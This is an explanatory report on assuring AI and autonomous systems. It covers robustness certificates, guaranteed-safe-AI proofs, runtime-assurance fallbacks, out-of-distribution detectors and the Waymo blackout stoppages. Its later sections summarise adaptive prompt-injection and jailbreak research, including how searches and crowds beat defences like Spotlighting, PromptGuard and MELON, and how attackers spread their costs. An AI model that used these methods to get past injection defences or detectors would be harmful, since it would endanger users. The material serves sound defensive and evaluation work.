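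The radius does not guarantee that the answer is right, since a classifier that consistently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign also gets one. It applies to one picture and must be recalculated for the next. It also has a small chance of being wrong, because the program estimates p_A and p_B from a sample of noisy copies. Using more copies improves the estimates but slows the system.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one smoothed classifier gave the right answer with a radius of at least 0.5 for about 49 per cent of pictures. At a radius of 2, the best figure was 19 per cent. More noise can produce larger radii, but it hides details that the classifier needs. Raising the noise level, σ, from 0.25 to 1 reduced ordinary accuracy from 67 per cent to 44 per cent.

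Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that other researchers have tried other kinds of noise to cover regions of different shapes, and that some have published negative results about the method. Emails are harder still, because nobody can add a small amount of noise to a word.

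### A proof about a whole system

A driverless car can read every sign correctly and still hit someone. David Dalrymple and colleagues therefore proposed guarantees about what an AI system does in its surroundings. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), they describe a family of approaches with three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the system's surroundings behave and respond to its actions;
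- a safety specification, which states what must and must not happen;
- a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world that the model describes.

The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability that the system breaks the specification. The world model should cover every possible effect that matters for the specification, but it does not have to be complete. Where details are uncertain, it should allow for more possibilities rather than fewer.

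A very simple world model for a car might assume that nobody steps into the road less than 20 metres ahead and that the brakes slow the car by at least 5 metres per second every second. The specification is that the car stops before it reaches anyone who steps out. Suppose the car travels at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres per hour) and reacts within half a second. It covers at most 5 metres before it brakes and at most 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres while braking. It stops within 15 metres, so it meets the specification.

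Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took up this idea in its Safeguarded AI programme, which it launched in 2024 with £59 million and Dalrymple as director. The original plan was for advanced AI to help build the world models and find the proofs, while human experts reviewed the models and specifications. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a fairly small program can check each step of a finished one, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. People still have to make sure that the AI proved the statement they wanted.

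### When the assumptions are wrong

On ice, the same car might slow by only 1 metre per second every second, and would then need 5 + 50 = 55 metres to stop. The proof is mathematically correct, but it applies only to a road without ice. The most common objection to the whole approach is that a proof holds only under the conditions someone has specified.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the description should be cautious. If the engineers assumed ice everywhere, the proof would also cover icy roads. But the highest speed at which it could guarantee a stop within 20 metres would fall from about 43 to about 21 kilometres per hour, even on dry days. Every danger the engineers add to the model can make the system less useful, and an attacker will look for one they left out. The proofs about ACAS Xu, for example, assume that the sensor readings are correct. If someone transmits a false position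 for the other aircraft, the network can give advice that suits the false position rather than the real one.

Critics also argue that many of the properties people care about are hard to state formally, however the specification is obtained. The ACAS Xu engineers got one of ten rules wrong in a system with five inputs and five possible answers. Rules for an AI assistant are harder to specify because its user keeps giving it new tasks. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent told to post a comment on one page of GitLab, a site for software projects. The agent should be able to open that page and write in the comment box, and do nothing else there. If the user next asks for a summary of the page, the permissions should change. By then the agent has read text that an attacker may have written, so letting it choose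 its own new permissions is risky.

### Proving something smaller

The hardest objection to answer directly is that the methods do not work on the largest models. Christodorescu and colleagues state that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce a policy correctly, and they suspect that building provable defences on such a model may be impossible. The competition results are consistent with both claims. Supporters of proof mostly reply that engineers should instead prove properties of a small network with a narrow task, or of the ordinary software around a large model.

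ACAS Xu is the best example of a narrow task. The competition also had 1,080 problems about two small networks that sort sentences, one of which recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The two best programs settled all 1,080, proving 418 and refuting 662. The designers suggest that such networks could filter what reaches a larger model. But a language model must first convert each sentence into a list of numbers, and each proof covers a region around the lists for known rewordings of one sentence. An attacker may find a rewording that falls outside the region, and the proofs do not cover the language model itself.

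Proofs about the surrounding software look more promising, and CaMeL's guarantee belongs to this kind. Suppose engineers want to prove that the mail assistant never sends a message to an address that is not on the permitted list at that moment. This is an invariant, a property that must hold in every run, whatever the input. The proof could go as follows:

1. When the assistant starts, it has sent nothing, so the invariant holds.
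2. Only one function in the software can pass a message to the mail server, and it first checks every address against the list.
3. Only the owner can change the list.
4. If the invariant holds before a step, it therefore still holds after it, whatever the model has read or requested. So it holds after any number of steps.

The argument does not depend on the model, so it works for a model with a million weights or a trillion. It does require showing that steps 2 and 3 are true of the real code. Garby and colleagues did this kind of work for their agent's interpreter, using computer-checked proofs.

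Such a proof covers only the software it describes. One of CaMeL's two leaks came from the code around the interpreter, so a proof about the interpreter alone would have missed it.

The software must also be able to determine what an action does. This is easy for a request to send a certain file to a certain address, but many agents operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can't distinguish sending a letter from closing a window. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a design named ceLLMate that instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites, which show what a click will do. The design relies on website developers to supply information about those messages, so a proof about ceLLMate would have to assume that this information is correct.

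## The view that a system should work only in known conditions and fall back outside them

A proof that a car can stop in time fails on ice, and nobody can list every other circumstance in which it would fail. Some engineers therefore write down the conditions in which they trust a system, have it check constantly whether those conditions still hold, and give it something simpler to do when they don't.

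Industries with dangerous machinery have long worked this way. A boiler's relief valve opens at a set pressure, regardless of what made the pressure rise or what the control software is doing. Some aircraft have a more elaborate version. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out during a turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A program called Auto GCAS calculated that the jet was about to hit the ground, a calculation that did not depend on why the pilot had stopped flying. It then levelled the wings and pulled the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

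### Writing the conditions down

Engineers call the conditions in which a driverless car is designed to work its operational design domain. It usually covers the roads, the weather, the traffic and the state of the car, and published standards suggest what to include. A useful entry sets a limit that the car can measure, so "light rain" is too vague. Part of a list might look like this, with invented figures.

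| Condition | Where the car may drive itself | How it could detect a departure |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Streets on its detailed map | Satellite position; mismatches between the map and the sensor readings |
| Rain | Up to 10 millimetres an hour | Rain sensor; fewer laser pulses returning from distant objects |
| Standing water | Up to 5 centimetres deep | Cameras, though they see only the surface; flood warnings from the city |
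| Traffic lights | Working, or dark and treated as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns | Cameras |
| Remote help | A person answers within 10 seconds | A timer |

Judging the depth of a puddle is harder than building a timer. The list also contains only conditions that somebody thought of, and the lorry carrying traffic lights down the motorway breaks none of these limits. Designers therefore also want a detector that flags any input unlike the training data.

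### A score for unfamiliar inputs

The simplest such detector uses numbers that an image classifier already produces. The network calculates a score z_k for each class k, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j)

The detector takes the highest of these probabilities and flags the picture if it falls below a threshold, such as 0.9. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this method still performs about as well as the best of the more complicated ones.

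Suppose a classifier trained only on cats and dogs gives a photograph a score of 4 for cat and 1 for dog. The highest probability is e^4/(e^4 + e^1), or about 0.95, so the detector accepts the picture, even though it could show an aeroplane. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so they only compare "cat" with "dog" and assign none to "neither". If the tail fin produces the pattern that distinguishes a cat's ears from a dog's, the network will label the aeroplane a cat with high probability.

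Inputs very far from the training data can get even higher probabilities. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks that use the same kind of neuron as the lane-keeping example. If someone keeps scaling up an input, the neurons eventually stop switching on or off, and the differences between the scores then grow roughly in proportion to the input. Making the input ten times as large then turns a lead of 3 for "cat" into about 30, and the probability of "cat" becomes almost exactly 1.

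Researchers have partly fixed this. Hein and colleagues used a method similar to adversarial training to lower the probabilities far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that is certain to get the highest probability once an input is far enough away. Photographs cannot be infinitely far from the data anyway, because colour values have a maximum.

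A 2021 study by Pearce and colleagues, summarised in *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026), found that unfamiliar inputs that share features with familiar ones cause more failures than extreme inputs do. Adding an extra class for "anything else" helps less with these inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice.

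The benchmark results are poor. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with the highest-probability score and several similar scores, setting each threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar pictures passed. On average, over 60 per cent of the unfamiliar pictures also passed. With a language model trained to judge how two sentences relate, more than 92 per cent of the unfamiliar examples passed in each of two tests. One of those tests used the same task with different sentences, so many of its misses may have been harmless.

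The threshold also causes false alarms, since 5 per cent of familiar pictures fall below it. A camera that takes ten pictures a second would trigger one every two seconds on average. Some of these pictures are ambiguous, like a photograph of both a cat and a dog. A designer could require several flagged pictures in a row before the system falls back, but pictures taken a tenth of a second apart look much the same, so one false alarm will often be followed by others.

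Larger models are better at detecting unfamiliar pictures, but the improvement with size is slow. For the largest model in their study, Li and colleagues gave a simple detector examples of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, an advantage that no designer has in practice. When comparing one of each, the detector still rated the familiar picture as the less familiar one more than 5 per cent of the time. They also point out that detection can conflict with robustness. People want a car to recognise a pedestrian in fog rather than report that the fog is unusual. When they trained a small classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar pictures, its accuracy on blurred or otherwise altered pictures of familiar things fell by over 10 per cent.

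### NASA's early anomaly detector

Detectors work better on machines whose behavior repeats. The National Science and Technology Council's 2016 plan describes the Inductive Monitoring System, which NASA developed in 2003 because monitors based on engineering models were inadequate. Some parts were too complex to model in detail, or the design information was missing. According to NASA's *Inductive System Monitors Tasks* (2008), the program learns only from normal operation, so it needs no examples of failures. The classifiers that guard Claude, by contrast, learn from examples of attacks.

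The program treats all the readings taken at one moment as a single point. It sorts the points from normal operation into groups and measures how far each new point is from those groups. Suppose the pressure in a pipe is normally about 1,000 units when a valve is open and 2,800 when it is closed. A reading of 2,800 with the valve open would trigger an alarm, but a monitor that checked each sensor separately would miss it because both values are normal on their own.

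NASA reports that the program found signs of a gyroscope failure on the International Space Station nearly 15 hours before it happened. Iverson (2005) applied the program to launch data from Columbia, the space shuttle that broke up in 2003, and it flagged an anomaly shortly after a piece of foam hit the shuttle. For the C-130 transport plane, NASA says the program could predict a failed engine start three starts ahead. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, spent $70,000 on that trial and almost immediately saved ten times that amount through lower maintenance costs and fewer delays.

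The gyroscope and Columbia results come from records of past failures, and none of these successes includes a false-alarm rate. The program has also worked live, catching real and simulated engine faults during 25 test flights of an F/A-18 jet. NASA recommends it for systems with recurring behaviour. That description fits a valve, which repeats the same cycle thousands of times, better than a busy street, which never looks exactly the same twice.

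### Switching while recovery is still possible

A car can also be safe without recognising that a scene is strange, provided it can still stop. Runtime assurance relies on this. Its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes its parts as an advanced controller that nobody has certified, a simple controller, and a switch between them. Engineers certify the simple controller and the switch in advance. The design works as follows:

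1. Engineers state what must never happen, such as a vehicle hitting a wall.
2. They work out the safe set, which contains every state from which the simple controller can always prevent it.
3. The advanced controller proposes an action.
4. The switch calculates which states the vehicle could reach before the next check if the action goes ahead.
5. If all of them are in the safe set, the switch allows the action. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.
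6. The advanced controller gets control back when the vehicle is safe again, or when it meets a stricter condition that the engineers have set.

For example, a delivery van might be driving towards a wall at its top speed of 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). The simple controller only brakes. The brakes take 0.4 seconds to respond, during which the van covers 8 metres, and then slow it by 5 metres per second every second. Braking takes another 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres, so the van needs 48 metres to stop. The switch checks the distance ten times a second, and the van can cover 2 metres between checks. The advanced controller may therefore stay in charge only if the wall is at least 50 metres away at each check. If the wall is 51 metres away at one check, the advanced controller stays in charge. At the next check the wall is 49 metres away, so the simple controller brakes and the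 van stops a metre from the wall.

If the switch activated only when the wall was 30 metres away, the van would not have hit anything yet, but a crash would be certain. It would roll for 8 metres, brake for 22 and hit the wall at about 48 kilometres per hour. The switch therefore needs a stricter rule than one that only forbids touching the wall. Hobbs and colleagues make the same point with a car moving at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall.

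As with the proof about the mail assistant's software, the guarantee holds whatever the advanced controller does, so developers can update that controller without repeating the proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends runtime assurance for systems whose learned parts nobody can fully verify. Even the simple controller may not need a proof in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks while the system runs. In simulations, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks avoided collisions, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

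Cautious assumptions make the system less useful here too. If the engineers assume the brakes are only half as strong, the switch has to act 90 metres from the wall instead of 50. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues try to reduce this loss for mobile robots by recalculating the safe set as conditions change and choosing among several backup controllers. They report that their robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

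The switch also needs the distance to the wall, so it never triggers if the van's neural network fails to detect the wall. Auto GCAS has an advantage because it can compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground. No stored map shows where pedestrians are, so runtime assurance for a car still depends on the network that detects them.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco. *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* (Jacobs) reports that Waymo had more than 800 driverless taxis in the Bay Area. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars that stopped in the middle of the street during rides, with their hazard lights flashing.

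Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that a choice is safe. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution in its early days, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. This time too many cars sent requests at once, and those that had to wait for an answer added to the traffic jams.

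Waymo had about 70 people on duty at any one time to help its entire fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars, or about 36 per person. Suppose each request takes a minute, so the staff can answer 70 a minute. At 60 requests a minute hardly any cars wait, but at 80 the queue grows by 10 every minute, reaching 300 cars after half an hour. A modest increase in requests can therefore bring much of a city's fleet to a halt. CBS News also reports that the mobile network failed and cut cars off from the staff, a cause that Waymo's own account does not mention.

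Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) gives a timeline of the evening. At 4 p.m. Waymo said it was still serving the city. At 5.46 the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of the company's cars was stopping a fire engine from reaching a fire. Waymo suspended the service at 6, and at 8.24 she replied that all the locations he had reported were clear.

The Voice of San Francisco puts the total at almost 1,600 stoppages. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is nearly twice the local fleet, so it probably means stoppages too. By its account, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once spent 53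 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A Waymo representative told the state regulator that its cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

Waymo has since updated its whole fleet so that cars receive information about regional power cuts and cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It also told the city that it had trained its hotline staff further, begun to rank problems by urgency and set up a communication line that stays open during large events. At a hearing in March 2026, it would not say how many remote workers it has per car or when it could respond faster.

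The update should shorten the queue, but it also means that the cars act with less human confirmation in a situation where Waymo used to want it. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they can, although Waymo's account does not include how many of them a person had confirmed. As far as the public accounts show, the planning for dark traffic lights worked for one car at a time and did not limit how many cars could request help at once.

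### When falling back does harm

The cars did harm that evening by standing still, but a fallback can also go wrong in other ways. In July 2026, Waymo cars stuck in holiday traffic ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian, then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually closed, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

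Supporters can reply that these are bad fallbacks, and that engineers should design better ones. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback may be to fly in a safe circle, and a spacecraft can move to a safe orbit. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that Waymo's cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and blamed regulators for requiring one. Pulling over would have helped wherever there was room at the kerb. A fallback also needs certain conditions, such as a free space or a charged battery, and designers have to check those too.

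The harm also has to be weighed against the crashes that caution prevents. Waymo's data show that its cars are much less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. But Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found disruption to emergency services and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Crash statistics don't include harm from delays, such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late.

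An attacker may trigger the fallback on purpose. In 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. A stopped car can block a street, but that is usually better than a crash. Designers can make such attacks less rewarding with a graded response, in which the car first slows down, then pulls over, and stops in its lane only as a last resort. They can also make the fallback harder to trigger, but then the car will react later to real problems.

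Another objection is that many systems can fall back at the same moment, and the San Francisco case is the best evidence for it. Seventy people are plenty for 2,500 cars if the cars need help at different times, but a power cut affects a whole city at once. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of the internet and society, points out that some robotaxis blocked others. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent. An attacker who could shut down the power or the mobile network might produce the same result.

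Waymo's critics mostly want better preparation for such events. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, said the power cut was not a rare exception, since California often loses power. She wants the federal government to require backup remote staff. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University suggests mock disaster drills with city officials. Drills would probably have exposed the queue. They would help less with events that nobody thinks to rehearse, but floods should be foreseeable. In November 2026, several Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco when water rose as high as three feet in places, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

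Operating conditions are hardest to specify for a general-purpose assistant, because its owner may ask for anything and any text may arrive in her inbox. The mail assistant's developers could narrow its job, for example to arranging meetings. It would then read invitations, propose times and leave everything else to her, but many people would find it less useful.

The developers could also borrow the idea behind the van's switch and have the software fall back when a mistake could not be undone, instead of when an email looks unusual. The owner can undo archiving but not sending, so the software should save each outgoing message as a draft or hold it for ten minutes. She might still approve drafts carelessly, and a stranger can make this problem worse by sending enough odd emails to fill her drafts folder.

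## What tests can show about an attacker who adapts

How much effort the mail assistant's developers should put into drafts and delays depends on how often attacks would succeed without them. The developers would normally find this out by having a team attack the system and report the attack success rate. Many readers treat a low rate as evidence of security, while others think it mostly measures how weak the attacks were.

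The disagreement is largely about fixed attacks, which testers take from an existing collection, often written for other models. A real attacker can study the defence and keep revising the attack until it works or the budget runs out. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack, and it may succeed against a system that withstands every text in a collection.

### Twelve defences tested again

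Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities made the case for adaptive testing in October 2025. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, took twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections and attacked them again. Most of the twelve had originally reported success rates near zero. The team used four families of attack:

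- calculations on the model's internal numbers, to find changes to a text that bring the attack closer to success;
- reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model on its own results;
- automated search, in which a language model keeps rewriting the most promising attempts;
- people, more than 500 of whom entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the team chose the attacks it thought most likely to work. The table gives the results of the automated ones.

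| How the defence works | Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adds text that reminds the model what to do | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Uses a separate model to detect attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden check that a hijacked model should fail | Data Sentinel | 100% |
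| | MELON | 95% |

Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content. Fixed attacks from AgentDojo had succeeded against these two defences as rarely as 1 per cent of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded over 95 per cent of the time.

The detailed results vary by model. The 1 per cent figure is for Spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign, a model already trained against injections. With Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attacks succeeded 28 per cent of the time and the search succeeded 99 per cent of the time. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attacks never worked, while the search succeeded 47 per cent of the time with Spotlighting and 75 per cent with no defence. Spotlighting therefore seems to have helped a little on GPT-5 Mini, although the team believes a larger budget would break that model too.

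Knowledge of the defence also helped the attack. MELON, one of the defences, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares the two sets of actions. The search beat MELON 76 per cent of the time with no information about how it worked, and 95 per cent of the time with a full description.

People did better still, at least as a group. On each of the 29 scenarios that both faced, at least one person in the competition succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69 per cent with up to 800 attempts per scenario. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search. The comparison favours the group because it had many independent starts and the search had only one.

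Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker with ample computing power could break each defence, and did not study what an attack would cost. When attacking the detectors, the search also received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger sending emails would not. But the search did not need a huge number of attempts. Where it succeeded, the median number before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence.

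The figures do not provide a ranking of the defences, because the benchmarks and attacks differed. The team also left out CaMeL and similar designs because, in most of the chosen scenarios, the agent makes its plan before it reads any hostile text, so the attacks were bound to fail. The results are therefore evidence against relying on a model to recognise or resist an attack, but they provide little evidence about reference monitors.

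### From one attempt to a hundred

Many published attack success rates are for single attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 1 per cent chance per attempt therefore becomes about 63 per cent over a hundred attempts.

That figure can be far too high if some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and attacks always succeed on one and never on the other 99. The average success rate is 1 per cent, and an attacker who makes a hundred attempts at a randomly chosen task still has only a 1 per cent chance of success. A single-attempt rate of 1 per cent can therefore lead to a success rate anywhere from 1 to 63 per cent after a hundred attempts, or higher if the attacker learns from failures, so testers have to make the hundred attempts to find out.

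### What 300 clean trials show

A test with no successful attacks does not establish a rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that the result still allows, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the rate is probably below 1 per cent.

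An attacker whose attempts each have a 1 per cent chance of success still has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. To claim that this chance is less than 5 per cent, the developers must show that the success rate per attempt is below about 0.05 per cent, which takes roughly 5,800 trials with no successful attack.

Tests of adaptive attacks are often small. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes a defence that its developers tested against six adaptive attacks, more than most teams try. But they used only 40 cases. Even if a defence blocked every attack in 40 cases, the true success rate of attacks could still be about 7 per cent.

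The 3/n rule also covers only inputs drawn in the same way as those in the test. Pai (2026), in *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, ran 90 trials of a fixed, openly worded injection against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence. None succeeded, so the rule gives an upper limit of about 3.3 per cent on the success rate for that wording. The limit did not apply to injections reworded to resemble the surrounding document, of which 13 out of 90 (14.4 per cent) succeeded. Against an older Gemini model, the fixed wording succeeded more often than the reworded injections (38.9 against 21.1 per cent), so testers cannot assume they know which kind is harder to resist.

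An adaptive attacker bases each trial on the results of the last, so the trials are not random draws. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds against nine set-ups designed to protect planted secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked, but no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary code checked each answer before the user saw it.

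The formula would put the leak rate below 0.02 per cent, but the 15,000 attacks were not independent samples. A more modest reading is that this attacker found no way through with this much effort. The task also suited the defence, since it is easier for software to look for a planted secret than to detect whether a sentence reveals something from a medical letter.

### Crowds of attackers

Public competitions bring in people who have no stake in the defence. Gray Swan, a security company, ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025 that drew nearly 2,000 participants, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. More than 60,000 of those attacks, about one in 30, made an agent break its rules.

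A later Gray Swan competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, gave attackers a harder task, because they had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and also give the user a final answer that did not reveal it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 people. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, even a 0.5 per cent rate would give an attacker a 39 per cent chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts.

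For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, and the participants were not running out of ideas when the competition closed.

Success rates from open competitions are hard to interpret, because participants choose what to attack and a few skilled people account for many of the successes. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, 9.3 per cent of attempts on one Gemini 2.5 Flash scenario succeeded without a detector and 23.8 per cent succeeded with the PromptGuard detector on. The two versions probably attracted different people or different amounts of effort, since PromptGuard is very unlikely to have helped the attackers that much.

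Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Both advantages, which real attackers often lack, push the rates up. But the average includes beginners, so it understates what an expert could do, and "upper bound" seems too strong.

The Arena has become a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in April, June, July and August 2026. It also describes a new three-week public contest to attack agents as companies sell them. Reflection, a co-sponsor, calls this the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind. Attacks on finished products would help address a common complaint that the earlier rounds tested models in simulated settings.

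*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a contest in March and April 2026 with 21 attacking programs and 20 defending ones, all built on the same small model. In a baseline test with 50 trials per scenario, attacks succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time in seven of the 21 scenarios and never in three. An average success rate across all the scenarios would depend mainly on which ones the organisers picked.

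Some systems did survive, including a payment agent in *APort Vault* (2026) that people tried to talk into sending money to someone its policy did not allow. People attacked the hardest of the five levels 853 times, but nobody claimed its $5,000 prize. The agent had an authorisation layer outside the model, so the result fits the case for external limits. However, nearly 98 per cent of the attacks on all levels came within one week, and $5,000 is much less than an attacker might hope to steal from a real bank.

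### A stronger attacker against the same models

By autumn 2026, recent Gemini models and some Claude models failed on less than 1 per cent of attacks saved from the Arena, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). Replaying saved attacks is a fixed test, even when people devised them through trial and error. The Google DeepMind team therefore built an adaptive attacker from 16 AI agents that share notes, and ran it on 100 scenarios with up to 320 attempts per scenario.

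They also varied the model powering the attacking agents. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 150 attempts.

| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 87 | 89 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 18 | 30 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 23 | 27 | 66 |
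| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

The bottom row shows most clearly how a clean result can mislead. Gemini 4 Argon never failed in 100 scenarios with any of the three Flash models as the attacker, and the 3/n rule would put its failure rate below 3 per cent. With Argon as the attacker, the rate is 13 per cent after 150 attempts and 34 per cent after 320. If each attempt had stayed equally likely to succeed, the rate would have reached only about 26 per cent after 320 attempts, so the attacker may have been learning, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

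The table also shows that, against the same attacker, the newest model is far harder to hijack than the oldest. Most of that advantage remains when the attacker improves too. When each model attacks itself, the success rates are 83, 18, 27 and 13 per cent, and most of the improvement came between the first two. Three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did much worse than Argon. The strongest attacker succeeded against them in at least 95 per cent of scenarios within 150 attempts.

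The planted instructions asked for harmless but irrelevant actions, such as recording a blood pressure reading while the agent was booking a tutor. Kurakin and colleagues chose these to measure whether a model ignores outside instructions, separately from whether it recognises harm. A model that records the reading might still refuse to forward the mailbox, so these rates don't estimate how often someone could steal a letter. The team had also switched off Google's defences outside the model.

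In a smaller test with those defences on, a version of the attacker hijacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts. A publicly available adaptive attack succeeded in 2. A developer who had used only the public attack would have reported a success rate of 2.5 per cent instead of 7.5 per cent.

### Whether an attack is worth the effort

Defenders of current systems can accept all this and still object that adaptive tests don't measure what matters in practice, which is whether an attack costs more than it brings in. Almost any product fails against an opponent with unlimited time, and companies use locks and passwords anyway.

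On this view, the trend is encouraging. AISI's expert needed hours instead of minutes to jailbreak a newer system, and the Gemini results suggest similar progress against prompt injection. The company also has more chances to notice an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts.

Attacks can become easier again without any change to the product. Gemini 3.8 Flash became much easier to hijack once a better attacking model existed, and anyone with access to such a model has that advantage. An attacker can also buy the mail assistant the victim uses, practise on their own mailbox and send only the attack that works, so the victim's software may receive only one attempt.

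An attacker can spread the cost of finding an attack across all its targets. Suppose the search costs $1,000 and the resulting email works on one assistant in a hundred. If the attacker sends it to 100,000 people, it succeeds 1,000 times, at a search cost of $1 per success. Some attacks also carry over from one model to another, and Zou puts the share that do at 15 to 50 per cent in *Current State of AI Agent Security*.

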